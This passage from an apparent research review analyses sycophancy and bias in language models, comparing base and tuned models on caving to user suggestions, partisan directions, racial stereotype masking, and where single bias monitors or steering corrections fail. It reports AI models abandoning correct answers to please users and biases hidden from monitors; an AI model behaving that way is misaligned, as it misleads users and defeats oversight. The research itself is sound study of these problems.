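These averages leave out Qwen. The user's suggestion changed less than the other cues did (0.13 against 0.19), and it was the only cue with a clear trace in the base models. These results count against the narrow version of the objection. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a broader version remains possible, because tuning may make a model rely more on everything in its context. Wrongly labelled examples, for instance, implicitly indicate what kind of answer the user wants.

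### Claims in a prompt and objections in a conversation

Yao and colleagues argue that counting changed answers confuses two quantities. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one in log-probability, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 can overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 4, so a confident model may keep its answer even when the suggestion affects it as much as it affects a less confident model.

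Yao and colleagues measured both in 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). Tuning multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty. Tuned models therefore often switched less than their base models when the prompt contained "I think the answer is X", even though it affected them no less. This is the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. The chat template doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without it. But they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared only the letters of the available options, while Gupta and colleagues compared all letters from A to P. Yao and colleagues' format probably makes a base model's knowledge easier to elicit.

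The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. In ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is usually wrong, base and tuned models agreed on the order in 196 of 200 cases. Tuning seems to have amplified this difference in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the extra push from a professor or the user grew from about one logit to between two and four, but it barely changed the extra push in the Llama family. Much of the push came from the letter itself, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

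Results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Tuned models typically abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. If the user named an alternative, tuned models switched on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Tuning seems to create this tendency to give way, or at least to connect it to the output. The heads that respond to "Are you sure?" differ in part from the opinion heads, which is consistent with the two biases having separate origins.

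### Which stage of tuning matters

In OLMo-2, most of the measured change in sycophancy occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. The share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after this stage, and the directions already had a mean cosine of 0.83 with the final ones. OLMo-2 is the only family for which Gupta and colleagues tested the intermediate stages. Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how optimising for preferences can strengthen it.

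In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every stage of three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On one benchmark, base models gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time when a user argued with them. This conflicts with the firmness that Yao and colleagues saw, but the two tests may not measure the same thing, because the user's arguments on this benchmark included justifications and citations, and the base models often wrote malformed replies.

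Yang and colleagues also projected the training data onto a sycophancy direction. Supervised and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks, because they estimated the direction at a single answer letter but averaged projections over whole replies. High-scoring texts contained many words like "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Preference training also uses the contrast between two replies, and the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three models. The volume of data is a poor measure of how strong that contrast is.

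Preference-training methods also differ in how they change a model's activations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six methods and used probes to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. The probes became more accurate after KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad, and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. PPO and SimPO changed little, while DPO and ORPO made the probes less accurate in two of the three models. DPO still raised Llama's score on a general conversation test slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, so lower probe accuracy doesn't imply a worse model. ORPO cut the same score to 2.12, which suggests that it simply damaged Llama. The starting models had already been tuned and the study ran no causal tests, so these results concern further tuning rather than the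 origin of a bias.

### Partisan text before and after tuning

The best-known case of masking is political slant. Tam's steering study used only the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It found a partisan direction by logistic regression on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and this direction separated the two parties at layer 18 with an AUROC of 0.945. The difference of means reached only 0.715, so the choice of estimator matters here too. Removing the partisan direction worked unevenly, and the model still wrote that Medicare for All would "be a step back for patient care".

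In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) then compared the base and tuned models on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the foundation's own voice, while the tuned model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The standard deviation of the projections onto the partisan direction fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the tuned one. Five sparse-autoencoder features for political content, such as attacks on President Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one.

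Tam also steered both models along single features. When steered with the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output.

The word "cuts" is too strong, because the earlier study changed the tuned model's text by steering along the full direction. At the same strength, steering along the full direction moved the partisan score by 12, while steering along a single feature moved it by at most 1.46, so the tuned model may only need stronger steering. Tam also points out that the partisan score moved equally in both models, but this follows from adding the same vector to both and doesn't show how either model processes it.

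The prompt format may explain some of the difference too. In the steering study, the tuned model continued each sentence directly, while in *The Neutral Mask* it wrote full replies, such as "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform", which suggests that Tam used the chat template. If so, the last token was the same template marker in every prompt, which alone could bring the projections closer together.

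Tam warns that the direction came from the tuned model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. Even the tuned model's scores partly measure style. Their average was on the Republican side although the model's text was neutral, and the largest varying contribution came from a feature for numbered lists and formal prose. A better test of masking would fit a separate direction to the base model, give both models the same plain text, and steer each along both directions.

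### When tuning hides a concept

Tuning can also make a bias worse by weakening the representation of a related concept. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. Biased answers to explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one. Biased answers to implicit prompts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the tuned model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time.

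Sun and colleagues tested how the smaller 8B models represented "black" and "white" by patching those words' activations into a prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the base model raised the scores of both answers about equally, while activations from the tuned model raised the score of "colour" by 0.188 more than that of "race". The researchers suggest that the tuned model doesn't recognise the topic as race, so its safeguards stay inactive.

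They then replaced the two words' activations in the tuned 8B model with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered the rate of biased pairings to 42.4% and also reduced explicit bias.

These interventions are good evidence that reading the words as race changes the model's answers. It is less certain that safeguards explain the change, because the tuned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, where the topic was plain. Recognising race evidently did not reliably activate any safeguard. It is also debatable whether pairing "black" with "revolver" is a racial stereotype if the model takes "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues count it as one because a reader could take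 it that way.

### Whether different cues share a direction

Gupta and colleagues compared the directions for their seven cues. In Qwen, four of these directions were close together: those for the user's suggestion, the irrelevant fact, the wrongly labelled examples and the "squares" examples. This cluster was weaker in the other models.

| Tuned model | Mean cosine among the four cues | Mean cosine among other pairs of cues | Cosine of user's suggestion with fabricated earlier answer |
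|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.25 |

The researchers picked the four cues by looking at Qwen's cosines, which inflates the Qwen figure. However, the models also differed in a separate test, where a direction from one of these cues predicted caving to another with an average AUROC of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Whether two biases overlap therefore depends on the model. The last column also shows that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar direction, since both of its cues show the model an answer that someone has supposedly already chosen.

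The steering results were less clear-cut. In Llama, subtracting a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of caved answers, subtracting another cue's direction corrected 21.9%, and subtracting a random direction corrected 0.8%. The figures for Qwen were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Directions that look almost unrelated in Llama therefore have similar effects when subtracted.

Noise and the way the method combines layers could both make Llama's directions look more distinct than they are. For the wrongly labelled examples, directions for the same cue from different question sets had a mean cosine of only 0.23, so directions for different cues could hardly match more closely. The method also joins all layers into one vector, which gives most weight to the layers where the differences are largest. For example, if two cues have identical differences of length 1 in a middle layer and perpendicular differences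 of length 5 in a late one, their overall cosine is 1/(1 + 25), or 0.04, even though their directions in the middle layer are identical.

The shared part may represent how weakly the model favors its answer, since under the push-and-lead account any cue should succeed more often when the answer's lead is small. Nobody has tested this. A researcher could build a direction from weakly and strongly favored answers to questions without cues, then measure how much of the correction it reproduces.

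### Agreement, truth and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether sycophancy has a single direction. They distinguished agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used simple sums and factual questions that the model could answer on its own. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering along each direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and only slightly changed the other two. The pattern held in smaller Qwen and Llama models.

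Praise clearly has its own direction. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because they differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose the model has one signal **a** for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular signal **t** for giving a true answer. Genuine agreement is then a + t and sycophantic agreement is a − t, while the two kinds of disagreement are −a + t and −a − t. If all four cases are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with the other three cases gives directions along a + t and a − t, whose cosine is

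$$\cos = \frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

The cosine falls from 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a to 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The observed split could therefore arise because the model computes whether the claim is true in the middle layers, while using a single agreement signal for both true and false claims. The selective steering is also consistent with this explanation, since adding a − t pushes the model towards agreeing with a false claim, but the two parts work against each other on a true claim.

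Vennemeyer and colleagues are right that sycophancy isn't just one overactive agreement signal, but their results don't require a separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Steering along a and t separately would help decide between the two accounts.

### What this means for a single monitor or correction

A single score meant to detect every form of bias would miss many cases in Llama, because a direction from one cue often predicts caving to another little better than chance. A score that works in Qwen could fail in another model of similar size. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, a monitor for sycophantic agreement would also flag responses just as readily when the user was right.

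The race experiments point to a more serious gap, because a low reading from a monitor for the concept of race would not rule out bias. The monitor would be least likely to react when the tuned model treats "black" as a colour, which is when the model's answers to the implicit prompts were most biased.

Correction seems to generalise better than detection, since one cue's direction worked well against another. In Llama, however, this took five times the strength that met the 90% requirement, and it spoiled more than a tenth of the answers on which the model had resisted. The average over cues can also hide failures on individual cues. Because the directions for the user's suggestion and the fabricated earlier answer have a cosine of −0.25 in Llama, subtracting one unit of the first adds a quarter of a unit along the second. Correcting for the user's suggestion could therefore make the model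 more likely to stick to the fabricated answer.

For AI judges, too, directions for other cues had less than half the effect of a cue's own direction. A safer design would keep a separate direction for each known cue, test each direction on all the other cues in the same model, and count how many correct answers each correction makes wrong.
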